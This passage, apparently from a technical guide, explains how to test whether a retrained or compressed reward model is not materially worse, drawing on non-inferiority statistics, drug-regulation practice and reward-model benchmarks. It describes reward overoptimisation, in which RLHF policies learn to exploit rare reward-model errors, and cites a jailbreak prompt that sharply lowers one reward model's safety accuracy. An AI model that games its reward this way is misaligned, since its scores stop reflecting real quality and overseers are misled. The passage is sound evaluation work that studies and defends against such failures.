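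The correction also lets more degraded reward models go unflagged. Suppose an audit covers ten alterations, and one has a p-value of 0.02 while the rest are above 0.05. The audit flags nothing, because the smallest p-value would have to be 0.005 or less. If the developer had tested that one alteration alone, the audit would have flagged it. A detection test's power to find a particular fault drops from 80% to a little under 50% once the developer adds nine harmless alterations. By contrast, when every condition has to pass a non-inferiority test, adding conditions can't make a degraded model more likely to pass.

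Non-inferiority tests need a correction when passing any one of them is enough. Suppose a developer compresses a reward model in ten different ways and will release any version that passes. If every version has lost exactly the margin, and the tests are independent and run at the 5% level, at least one version passes 40% of the time. Testing each version at the 0.5% level reduces this to about 5%, but requires 1.9 times as many pairs for the same power. Schultzberg and colleagues make the same distinction in Spotify's rule. They correct the significance level for tests of improvement because one significant improvement is enough to count a product change as a success.

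The developer also has to fix the list of conditions before testing. A developer who tests ten conditions, drops the two that failed and claims the reward model is sound under the other eight has chosen the claim to fit the results.

### Losses that add up

The intersection-union test limits the chance of a false claim about one candidate at one time, but it doesn't prevent losses from accumulating over successive updates. If each update may lose up to 2 points against its predecessor, ten updates can lower accuracy from 80% to almost 60%, even if every individual claim is true.

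Larger tests don't stop small losses from accumulating across updates. With 20,000 pairs and 5% discordance, an update that loses 1.5 points passes a test with a 2-point margin about 94% of the time, correctly, because its loss is below the margin. Ten such updates lose 15 points in total. A developer could divide the 2-point margin among the ten updates, allowing each a loss of only 0.2 points, but each test would then need about 77,000 pairs.

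Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. A new drug passes a non-inferiority trial against an older one, then becomes the reference for the next, and the standard slips with each trial. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines how bio-creep could arise in software that diagnoses or predicts disease. They studied this because the FDA was considering whether companies could update such software under a plan agreed in advance.

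In their simulations, the software has two measures of quality. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the software identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears. An update is acceptable if it is non-inferior on both measures, with a margin of 5 points, and better on at least one. Feng and colleagues considered two simple policies, each using tests at the 5% level:

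- **Baseline** compares every update with the original version.
- **Reset** compares every update with the version currently in use.

Neither policy limits errors over a long series of updates, so the paper defines error rates that a better policy could control. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it. The bad approval count (BAC) is the expected number of bad approvals within a window of recent time points.

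A second approach tolerates more mistakes when the software is improving. It uses benchmarks, which are approved versions that have also passed a test of superiority over the previous benchmark. Within the window,

bad approval ratio = bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks)

A matching ratio counts bad benchmarks, which are versions that became benchmarks without really being better. The denominator counts benchmarks because a company could easily inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two similar versions. The two ratios are together called BABR. The policy controls a slightly modified form of each, the expected numerator divided by the expected denominator.

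### How the stricter policies work

The policy that controls BAC tests each update against every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. Because an update must pass every comparison, each comparison can use the same significance level, as in an intersection-union test. If the data are inconclusive, the policy can retest the update as more data arrive, up to a deadline.

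The policy limits errors across updates with a budget. Each new update uses part of the budget as its significance level, and that amount returns to the budget when the update's tests leave the window. Feng and colleagues set the budget at 0.2 and the window at 15 time points, so an even split leaves a little over 1% for each update. The BABR policy works similarly but adds to its budget whenever a new benchmark appears.

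Each simulation was run 50 times. The table gives results from three of them, including one with a policy that always keeps the original. It shows specificity but not sensitivity, because sensitivity was similar. For bad approvals, it gives the highest average count in any window.

| Policy | Steady decline: final specificity | Bad approvals | Ups and downs: final specificity | Bad approvals | Large improvements: average specificity over the run |
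|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.7% | 0 | 69.7% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Baseline | 77.8% | 0.06 | 74.9% | 6.30 | 77.8% |
| Reset | 71.9% | 1.18 | 80.1% | 0.02 | 77.0% |
| BAC | 78.1% | 0 | 79.9% | 0 | 75.3% |
| BABR | 78.2% | 0 | 79.9% | 0 | 75.7% |

In the steady-decline scenario, each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Each update was within the 5-point margin, and Reset approved about nine on average. By the end, specificity had fallen by 6.8 points and sensitivity by 7.3, so both were outside the margin. The other policies approved about one update.

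Baseline failed in a different way. In the second simulation, the proposed updates improved for 15 time points and then alternately worsened and improved. Once the software was much better than the original, an update could lose most of the gains and still compare well with it. Baseline approved about 42 updates, and its average specificity over the run was 76.5%, barely above the 76.2% from approving everything.

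The stricter policies delay good updates. When each proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures, specificity under BAC averaged 1.7 points less than under Reset. Feng and colleagues write that the final versions under BABR and Reset differed by 4% on average, but their table gives both a final specificity of 80.2%. The table does show a slower start for BABR, which averaged 75.7% over the run, compared with 77.0% for Reset.

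With only 50 runs, a count of zero can't establish that bad approvals are very rare. A proof that the BAC policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals within the budget is stronger evidence, but it assumes that each test has its stated error rate and that the population stays constant. The second assumption often fails in RLHF, where the answers of the model being trained keep changing. In another simulation, changing conditions kept switching which of two versions was better. BAC ended with a specificity of 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for keeping the original.

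The definition of an acceptable update also needs to change, because a compressed reward model may improve only on cost. A developer could count cost as one of the measures. This would still protect against creep, because the update would have to be non-inferior in accuracy to every earlier approved version.

### What a fixed reference leaves open

Comparing each new reward model with the original limits the total loss. If the claim is true at a 2-point margin, the latest version is within 2 points of the original, however many updates came between them. This is the simplest protection against creep, and it is enough when the original is still the relevant standard.

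Comparing each update only with the original version doesn't protect improvements, as the Baseline results show. If an update raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, later versions can fall to just above 78% and still pass with a two-point margin. The developer can add the improved version as a second reference and require each update to pass against both. The extra test needs no correction because an update must pass both tests.

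Tests against the original also need more pairs as versions diverge. Suppose accuracy stays at 80% and each update changes the verdict from right to wrong or back on 5% of pairs, independently of earlier updates. After ten updates, about 26% of pairs would be discordant with the original, and testing a 2-point margin would take about 4,000 pairs instead of 773. The real figure would probably be lower, because updates tend to change verdicts on the same closely matched pairs.

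Wrong passes still accumulate when every version is compared with a fixed reference. If a developer proposes 20 updates that are each worse than the reference by exactly the margin, and tests each on fresh pairs at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

### Reusing the same pairs

A non-inferiority test assumes that the test pairs had no influence on the candidate reward model. The first update may satisfy this assumption, but the developer then uses the results to adjust the training and tests the next update on the same pairs. After several rounds, the reward model may do better on those pairs without being any better on others. Even a developer who never trains on the test pairs can cause this by repeatedly keeping the versions that score highest on them.

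Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by testing each update only on data collected after the company proposed it. They also mention the Ladder and the reusable holdout, two methods for contests in which many entries compete on one test set. Those methods can't evaluate an update that uses a new type of input, such as a medical measurement missing from the old data. This limitation matters less for a reward model, which normally still takes prompts and responses as input after an update.

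Suppose a developer tests ten successive updates on the same test set and learns only whether each one passed. Each candidate can depend on the earlier results, so there is one possible first candidate, at most two possible second candidates, four third candidates, and 1,023 in total over the ten rounds. Testing at a level of 0.05/1,023 keeps the chance of any wrong pass below 5%, however the developer responds to the results. With a 2-point margin and 5% discordance, the reused set needs about 2,810 pairs for 80% power in each test. Ten fresh sets with the same overall protection would need about 1,460 pairs each.

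Reuse needs less data in this calculation only because the developer sees so little of the test results. The guarantee fails if the test also reveals exact scores or which pairs the candidate got wrong, and developers normally want to know both. In that case fresh pairs are safer, and since only discordant pairs need labels, each set of 1,460 pairs would require about 73 labels.

### Checking results as they arrive

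Labels often arrive gradually, but running the test every day and stopping when it passes raises the rate of wrong passes. If a developer checks at ten equally spaced points, a candidate that has lost exactly the margin passes at least once in roughly 17% of studies.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated the same problem in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They recalculated an ordinary confidence bound as up to 1,000 observations arrived, and its cumulative error rate soon exceeded the intended 10%. They recommend a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that limits the chance that any of them is wrong, however often someone checks.

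Their system monitors a model in use and raises an alarm when

lower bound on current error rate > upper bound on original error rate + tolerance

The method ignores changes in the data that do little harm. In one experiment, researchers distorted images of handwritten digits and looked for a 10-point rise in errors. Only moving the digits within the image consistently raised errors that much, although a person would arguably find this the mildest distortion.

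Like Reward Auditor, this is a detection test, so the absence of an alarm doesn't certify the model. The same is true of two later methods, *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), which also start from the assumption that no harmful shift has occurred. To certify a reward model, the developer has to reverse the comparison and wait until the upper bound on the current error rate is below the original error rate's lower bound plus the margin.

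When data keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average error rate since monitoring began, which can hide a recent fall in quality. If a reward model's accuracy holds steady for 9,000 pairs and then drops 10 points on the next 1,000, its average accuracy falls by only 1 point. They suggest starting a new test at each time point to catch such changes sooner. However, with a 5% error rate per test, the average time before a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 20 time points, so each test has to be much stricter.

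### Sequential certificates with e-values

E-values, the measures of evidence that average no more than 1 under the null hypothesis, allow a non-inferiority test to be sequential from the start. For each preference pair, let X be 1 if only the candidate is right, −1 if only the reference is right, and 0 otherwise. A simple e-value for the pair is

e = 1 + λ(X + m)

The developer chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1, before seeing each pair, and multiplies the e-values together as pairs arrive. Under the null hypothesis, the candidate has lost m or more, so X averages −m or less and e averages no more than 1. The chance that the product ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, so the claim passes at the 5% level as soon as the product reaches 20.

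With a margin of 2 points and a λ of 0.35, each pair on which the versions agree multiplies the product by 1.007. A pair that only the candidate gets right multiplies it by 1.357, and one that only the reference gets right multiplies it by 0.657. If the versions disagree on 5% of pairs and are equally accurate overall, the product reaches 20 after roughly 800 pairs on average. For 80% of such candidates to pass, the developer should allow for about 1,200 pairs, compared with 773 for a test that analyzes the data only once. In return, the developer can stop early or extend an inconclusive study without weakening the 5% limit.

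Koobs and Koning propose a sequential version of TOST for equivalence. It keeps one running product as evidence against a material loss and another as evidence against a material gain. The smaller of the two is the evidence for equivalence. In their simulations with normally distributed data, this usually had more power over time than combining both sides at each step and multiplying the results. When the margins are equal in both directions, a method designed for that case did better still.

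*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) proves that sequential e-values are formally equivalent to methods that drug researchers already use when they change a trial partway through.

An anytime-valid test covers any number of looks at one candidate, but not a series of candidates. If ten updates are each tested on fresh pairs, the product for each would have to reach 200 instead of 20 to keep the chance of any wrong pass at or below 5%.

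## When does a passed test mislead?

A reward model can pass a non-inferiority test because it is sound, or because the test could not have detected the damage. Drug researchers call a trial's ability to detect a difference its assay sensitivity. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), which an international working group wrote, explains why this matters so much in non-inferiority trials. A superiority trial that lacks assay sensitivity misses a real benefit, so the company has a strong reason to run it carefully. In a non-inferiority trial, the same weakness can make an ineffective drug look as good as an effective one. The draft guideline on non-inferiority trials from the EMA, Europe's medicines regulator, tells companies to follow the same guidance.

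Errors that shrink the measured difference between two treatments or models can let a worse one pass. In a drug trial, this happens when patients don't take their pills, would have recovered anyway, or are recorded under the wrong outcome. In a test of a reward model, wrong labels, very easy pairs and a faulty scoring program can all have the same effect. More data doesn't help, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. Errors that only add random variation widen the interval, which makes the test harder to pass.

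A passed non-inferiority test usually provides no direct evidence that it could have failed. The FDA guidance therefore recommends looking at earlier trials of the same design, or adding a third group of patients who take a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect a difference. Similarly, a study meant to show that a drug does not cause a particular side effect should usually include another drug that does cause it.

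### Damaged reward models as controls

The matching safeguard for a reward model is to damage some copies of it deliberately, for example by training them on partly swapped labels or compressing them far more than the candidate. The developer then runs these copies through the same test as the candidate, with the same pairs, labels, scoring program and margin, and accepts the candidate's pass only if the damaged copies fail.

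The damaged copy should count as failing only if its whole confidence interval lies beyond the margin. Not passing is too weak a criterion, because almost no model would pass a test with 50 pairs. The developer also needs separate evidence that the damage matters, such as people judging that the damaged copy makes worse choices in best-of-n sampling. Copies with several levels of damage are more useful than one badly damaged copy, since a test that detects a 30-point loss may still miss a 3-point one.

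AI researchers rarely run such controls, but a study of machine translation shows that they can expose an evaluation that misses real flaws. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) had ten professional translators score Korean translations of English documents on a 100-point scale. Some translations came from a single system, while others combined sentences from several systems, which made the text inconsistent. The single-system translations averaged 86.11 and the mixed ones 86.93. The two sets were statistically equivalent within a margin of 3 points (p < 0.001), and they were also equivalent on all 14 automatic metrics.

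The damage was nevertheless easy to see when raters compared passages directly. Three raters read 102 matched pairs and chose the passage in each that read like the work of a single translator, and they picked the coherent one 87.3% of the time. With the usual method, raters score each sentence or paragraph, which leaves them little room to record that the parts don't fit together. With 18,420 judgments, the study was large enough to rule out a 3-point difference in scores, but those scores did not measure coherence.

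Ternovtsii and Bilak's comparison of language models included a "negative equivalence control", a model with the conventional design whose result fell just outside their margin. This is weaker than a damaged control, because the conventional model was better than the others. Their p-value below 0.001 is also for a difference from zero and doesn't show that the true difference exceeded the margin, so the control shows only that their measurements could detect some difference.

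In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) damaged reward models, as a developer might to make a control, by training them on the human preference dataset HH-RLHF with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped. Swapping 10% lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, although 11% of the model's preferences changed. Such a model would pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin and about 5,600 pairs about 80% of the time.

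It is unclear whether that model should fail the test. Best-of-n sampling improved less as Wu swapped more labels, and at 50% it was no better than choosing at random. But the reward model trained on unswapped labels scored the responses, so the experiment measured agreement with that model rather than with people. Wu also reports that swapping between 16% and 33% of labels, depending on the model, halved the average score gap. Some of that shrinkage follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. If people prefer one response 90% of the time, swapping 16.3% of the labels lowers that share to 77% in the training data, and the score gap that fits the data falls from 2.2 to 1.2.

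A control also has to suit the domain being tested. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models trained with some or all of their labels randomised. Their scores on RewardBench's safety pairs stayed between 74.3% and 89.5% unless all the labels were random, while their scores on difficult chat and reasoning pairs fell more. A damaged copy that fails on reasoning therefore doesn't show that the safety test would detect damage. To check the safety test, the developer could damage another copy by swapping labels only on safety examples.

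### Wrong labels make a loss look smaller

Suppose each test label is wrong with probability η, regardless of which model is right. Pairs on which both versions agree still cancel out, because a wrong label changes both verdicts together. On a discordant pair, a wrong label gives the credit to the wrong version. If d is the true difference in accuracy, the expected difference under these labels is

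(1 − η) × d − η × d = (1 − 2η) × d

When the label error rate η is 0.2, a true 3-point loss appears as 1.8 points, which is inside a 2-point margin. Label errors don't change the discordance rate, because exactly one version is still scored as right on each discordant pair. The standard error therefore stays almost the same while the measured loss shrinks.

Larger tests make this worse. If 5% of pairs are discordant, the candidate with a 3-point loss would pass at a 2-point margin about 8% of the time with 773 pairs, 35% with 20,000 and 88% with 100,000. With correct labels, it would pass 0.2% of the time with 773 pairs and almost never with either larger set.

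The developer can correct for this by multiplying the margin by 1 − 2η. When η is 0.2, a 2-point margin becomes 1.2 points. The number of pairs needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so the correction multiplies it by 1/(1 − 2η)². That is about 2.8 when η is 0.2, which raises the number from 773 to about 2,150.

Agreement between labellers gives a rough estimate of η. If two people make independent errors at the same rate, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their rate of agreement, A, is therefore (1 − η)² + η², which rearranges to

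(1 − 2η)² = 2A − 1

Wu cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators for HH-RLHF. On these assumptions, η is about 0.25 and the measured loss is about half the true loss. The 0.9-point drop from swapping 10% of the training labels would then correspond to a true loss of about 1.8 points. People may also disagree because their tastes differ, in which case some pairs have no correct label and the calculation does not apply.

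The relevant error rate is the one on discordant pairs, which is probably higher than the average because two versions of a reward model tend to disagree when the responses are close in quality, and people find those pairs hard too. The developer can estimate this rate by having several people label a sample of the disagreements. Using the majority of three independent labels would lower an error rate of 20% to 10.4%. But if unlabelled pairs are plentiful, collecting more pairs and labelling each disagreement once takes fewer labels. At a 2-point margin and 5% discordance, it takes about 107 labels, compared with 185 for three labels per disagreement.

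Label errors that favour one model are more dangerous, because no single correction factor removes them. Suppose the reference alone is right on 4% of pairs and the candidate alone on 1%, a true loss of 3 points. If the labels are wrong on 30% of the pairs that only the reference gets right (1.2% of all pairs) and correct everywhere else, the measured loss is only 0.6 points.

A passed test could mislead if a developer retrains a reward model on an AI judge's verdicts and then uses the same judge to label the test pairs. If the judge prefers long answers, the candidate learns that preference and scores higher on the test because of it. If the reference had learned from that judge instead, the judge's labeling errors would make a sound candidate look worse. The labels should therefore come from people or models that had no part in training either version.

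### Easy pairs, leaked pairs and scoring rules

Padding a benchmark with easy pairs makes the measured loss smaller, as in the earlier 2,000-pair example. A test can also become less sensitive to differences between poor models. In the study by Aledhari and colleagues, the eight language models that passed as equivalent were grouped near the maximum score for departing from expert answers. If raters seldom use the far end of such a scale, poor models will get similar scores even when their answers differ in quality.

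Aledhari and colleagues chose their 5-point margin partly because better models scored 30 to 48 points lower. That gap is evidence that the measure can separate good models from bad ones, but it doesn't show that the measure can tell two bad models apart or that a 5-point difference is harmless.

Leaked test pairs can completely hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose retraining lowers a reward model's true accuracy from 80% to 77%, but 15% of the test pairs were in the new training data and the model has memorised them. Its measured accuracy is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.77, or about 80.5%, so it appears slightly better than the reference. Searching the training data for exact copies would not catch slightly reworded pairs.

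Reward models from different developers may share such problems. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench had the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Progress on RewardBench also often failed to carry over to other benchmarks. This is a reason to test on pairs written after the candidate's training data was collected, although it doesn't prove that test pairs leaked.

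Scoring rules matter most for reward models that write out their verdicts, because a program has to extract the answer. In a small experiment, Singh applied two extraction rules to the same language model output on a set of mathematics problems. Measured accuracy was 23.2% under the stricter rule and 56.6% under the other, so the stricter rule credited only about 41% as many answers. If it missed correct answers from the reference and the candidate equally often, a true 3-point loss would appear as about 1.2 points. If compression also changed how the candidate formats its answers, the measured loss could be too small or too large.

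### Different inputs: reWordBench

Even a sensitive test with correct labels covers only the kinds of pairs it contains. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models on RewardBench pairs altered in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Seven of the models output a score and three write a verdict. Nine of the alterations use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks. Ten imitate everyday noise, including typos and paraphrases. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety.

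The table shows pairwise accuracy before and after six of the alterations. The starting figures vary because some alterations apply only to certain pairs.

| Alteration | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra quotation marks | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 92% → 90% |
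| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Swapped answer formats in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| Other response's code added at the end | 93% → 15% | 96% → 39% | 99% → 49% |
| One of four jailbreak prompts | 91% → 90% | 87% → 32% | 92% → 89% |

The first two models are only about a point apart on RewardBench as a whole, but 58 points apart with a jailbreak prompt that tells a chatbot to play an amoral character. A developer who replaced the first with the second after a successful RewardBench test would have introduced a serious safety problem. Among the seven models that output scores, the one that was most accurate on the original data lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

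In every mathematics pair in the original test, the better response puts its answer in a box and the worse one puts it under a heading, so a reward model can do well by recognising the format. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, one model lost 22 points and another lost none. Compression could destroy a model's ability to check mathematics but leave this shortcut intact, and the original pairs would not reveal the loss.

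Some of the drops are less worrying than others. Real users seldom shift every letter of a prompt 13 places, as one alteration does, or include the better response in the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, as another does. Paraphrasing and noisy transcription can also change a response's quality, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand. But the alterations were not tailored to any model, so a deliberate search for failures could find larger drops.

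A failed test can also mislead. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model normally and another to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. On difficult chat pairs, the second model scored 66.4% and the first 70.6%, so the second would probably fail a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. But on altered versions of those pairs, the second scored 57.7% and the first 54.1%. An AI judge also preferred the responses the second model chose in best-of-64 sampling. The judge had written the training paraphrases, which may have biased it towards that model, but accuracy on the original pairs was clearly an incomplete measure of the models' quality.

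A developer who expects varied inputs should therefore test the candidate against the reference on altered pairs as well. Measuring only how far each model's accuracy falls from its original level is not enough, because a candidate with a small drop may have started lower.

### Training finds rare errors

In RLHF, training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, so a rare error that hardly affects average accuracy can become common. By contrast, the frequency of typos and odd formats doesn't depend on how well the reward model handles them.

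*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible responses to one prompt.

| Response | How often the model writes it | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model correctly ranks about 92% of pairs of different responses drawn from this model. But best-of-n sampling selects the bad response whenever it appears among the n samples. The average results follow from the probabilities in the table.

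| Responses sampled | Share of final answers that are bad | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.635 | 0.537 |

The score keeps rising, while quality first improves and then falls below its starting point. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

The candidate can pass a non-inferiority test if its error is rare enough. Suppose the model writes the bad response only 0.2% of the time, and a reference ranks all three responses correctly. The candidate's accuracy is then about 0.8 points lower than the reference's, which is within a 2-point margin. Best-of-64 sampling would still return the bad response 12% of the time, and best-of-1,000 would return it 86% of the time. Reinforcement learning without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy could eventually lead the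 model to produce it almost every time.

Other errors, such as a constant added to every score, do not cause this harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation makes more common.

### The overoptimisation experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs, then optimised a policy against each one while tracking the gold model's score.

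The gold score rose and then fell under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. To describe the curves, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With d as its square root, the gain in gold score, R, was approximately

R = d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n sampling

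R = d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning

α describes the initial gain, and β how quickly errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. In the first formula, the gold score peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

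Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. Penalizing distance from the starting policy had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at a given distance, though this may depend on the training settings. The gold standard was itself a reward model, so the experiments could not detect any errors it shared with the smaller models.

They had guessed that two reward models with equal error on held-out pairs would hold up equally well when policies were optimised against them, but found only weak evidence for this. Later work gives more reason to doubt it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to different policies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict consistently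 beat verdict-only models on validation tasks. That advantage shrank, and often reversed, when developers trained policies with the reward models.

Recent experiments show the same rise and fall with newer methods. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with a cheap AI judge, GPT-4o mini, scoring each response against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

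The stronger judge can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in either judge could not make one curve fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that a bias that changes with the policy could. They therefore also examined the answers and found them increasingly uniform and template-like. Scoring each step on a random subset of the criteria reduced the later decline without lowering the peak.

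The decline can also begin almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a training run on legal questions in which the reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. The drop amounts to only 14 questions, but a comparison on 320 questions before and after the full run leaves little doubt that accuracy fell. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 changed the other way. At step 45 the KL divergence from the starting policy was still below 0.01, so staying close to that policy did not prevent the decline.

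Not every reward model causes a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis of best-of-n sampling and similar methods in which quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have also found quality rising and then falling when they trained a policy directly on preferences, without a reward model.

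### Retesting on the policy's own responses

A passed non-inferiority test supports the claim that the candidate is not materially worse on a particular population of pairs. The claim should name that population because it covers only those pairs, and worse performance elsewhere does not make it wrong. But a test on the starting policy's responses is of limited use in RLHF, where the reward model's own errors help determine which responses it will have to score next.

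Retesting on fresh responses makes those errors easier to find. In the earlier example, a bad response that the policy writes 0.2% of the time would appear in about 3 of 773 random pairs. If training has raised its frequency to 20%, it would appear beside a better response in about 250 of them, and the candidate's loss would be obvious. The responses should come from a policy trained with the candidate, because training with the reference doesn't push a policy toward the candidate's particular errors.

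The developer can run the reference and the candidate on these responses and have people label only the disagreements. The result still measures only the difference between the two models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If both the reference and the candidate have that fault, they will agree on the apologetic responses, and the candidate can pass while the policy gets worse.

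Finding a shared fault requires an independent measure of quality, such as blind human ratings of a sample of responses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking whether the reward model still ranks new responses as the independent measure does. If the two rankings agree less while the average score rises, there is less reason to trust the scores. The developer should choose the statistic and the sampling plan before looking at the new results, just as they would choose a margin in advance.

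How often to retest depends on how fast the policy changes. The medical run took about 240 steps to reach its peak, while accuracy in the legal run had fallen by step 45, so a schedule that suited the medical run would have been far too slow for the legal one. Some developers respond to drift by updating the reward model during training, as *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes, and each updated version then needs its own certificate.

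## How do drug regulators judge claims of sameness and absence of harm?

A company that wants to sell a copy of a drug has to show that the copy behaves like the original, and a company with a new drug may have to show that the drug doesn't harm the heart. Both are claims of no material difference, and the burden of proof is on the company. The table shows what four US rules set before anyone sees the data. The two diabetes rules date from 2008 and no longer apply.

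| Claim | Measure | The claim passes if | Highest rate of wrong passes | If it doesn't pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generic drug matches the original | Drug levels in the blood | The 90% interval for the ratio lies within 80–125% | 5% | No approval on that study, but the company can run another |
| A new drug doesn't disturb heart rhythm | Change in the QT interval, a timing on the heart trace | The upper bound is below 10 milliseconds | 5% | Closer heart monitoring in later trials |
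| A diabetes drug is safe enough for the heart to be approved | Ratio of cardiovascular risk with and without the drug | The upper bound is below 1.8 | 2.5% | No approval yet |
| A diabetes drug causes no unacceptable heart risk | The same ratio | The upper bound is below 1.3 | 2.5% | The question stays open |

### Generic drugs and the power approach

Two tablets can contain the same amount of a drug and still deliver different amounts to the bloodstream. *A Short History of Bioequivalence*, on the website of the consultancy BEBAC, reports that some patients taking the epilepsy drug phenytoin had seizures and others were poisoned after manufacturers changed their recipes without comparing the old and new versions in people. One change replaced the filler calcium sulphate with lactose. In 1969 John Wagner showed FDA officials how to compare versions by the area under the curve (AUC), which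 measures a person's total exposure to the drug over time. The agency ignored his approach because its leaders didn't believe there was a problem.

*History lessons*, a post on a forum for bioequivalence specialists, traces the FDA's "80/20 rule" to a workshop in December 1971. The rule was a form of the power approach. It treated two formulations as equivalent if a test found no significant difference between them and had at least 80% power to detect a difference of 20%.

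Schuirmann favoured TOST because the power approach passed too many bad copies and could reject a good one just because the study was precise. Neither method works well with a small study. One of his examples has about the precision of a study in 12 people whose blood levels vary by 25% from one dose to the next. In that example, TOST would accept two identical products a little under 25% of the time, and the power approach would almost never accept them. He wrote that the margin should be chosen by experts in medicine and drug formulation, "not by the statistician!"

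The FDA recommended TOST in 1992 and still does, but US law still defines bioequivalence in the older way. *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), the FDA's guidance for makers of generics, quotes the legal definition, under which a generic is bioequivalent if the rate and extent of its absorption "do not show a significant difference" from the original's. Read literally, that describes a test for detecting a difference, which a company could pass by testing very few people. The guidance prevents this by asking for a confidence interval within fixed limits.

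### The 80% to 125% rule

In the standard study, healthy volunteers take both products on separate occasions, in random order. The company measures the AUC and the peak concentration in the blood. For each measure, it calculates the ratio of the copy's geometric mean to the original's, with a 90% confidence interval. The usual limits for this interval in FDA's draft guidance *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022) are 80% and 125%.

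The limits are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, where ln 0.80 is −0.223 and ln 1.25 is +0.223, even though they aren't equally far from 100%. If the copy delivers 80% as much as the original, then the original delivers 125% as much as the copy, so it doesn't matter which product is on top of the fraction. The limits common in Schuirmann's time, 80% and 120%, didn't have this property. A ratio of 82% was inside them, but its inverse, 122%, was outside.

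The whole interval must fit inside the limits, so in practice generics have to be much closer to the original than the 20% average difference people sometimes think the rule allows. In the invented example below, the copy delivers 95% as much as the original in both studies. The standard deviation between doses in the same person is 0.25 on the log scale.

| Volunteers | Observed ratio | 90% interval | Verdict |
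|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 95% | 84% to 108% | Passes |
| 12 | 95% | 79% to 114% | Doesn't pass |

With 24 volunteers, the observed ratio has to be between about 91% and 110% to pass.

The FDA says the limits reflect a clinical judgment that products outside them should not reach the market. It applies the same limits to a broad range of drugs, so companies can't choose a margin to suit their data. But the consequences of a wrong dose differ between drugs, and a single margin can't reflect those differences.

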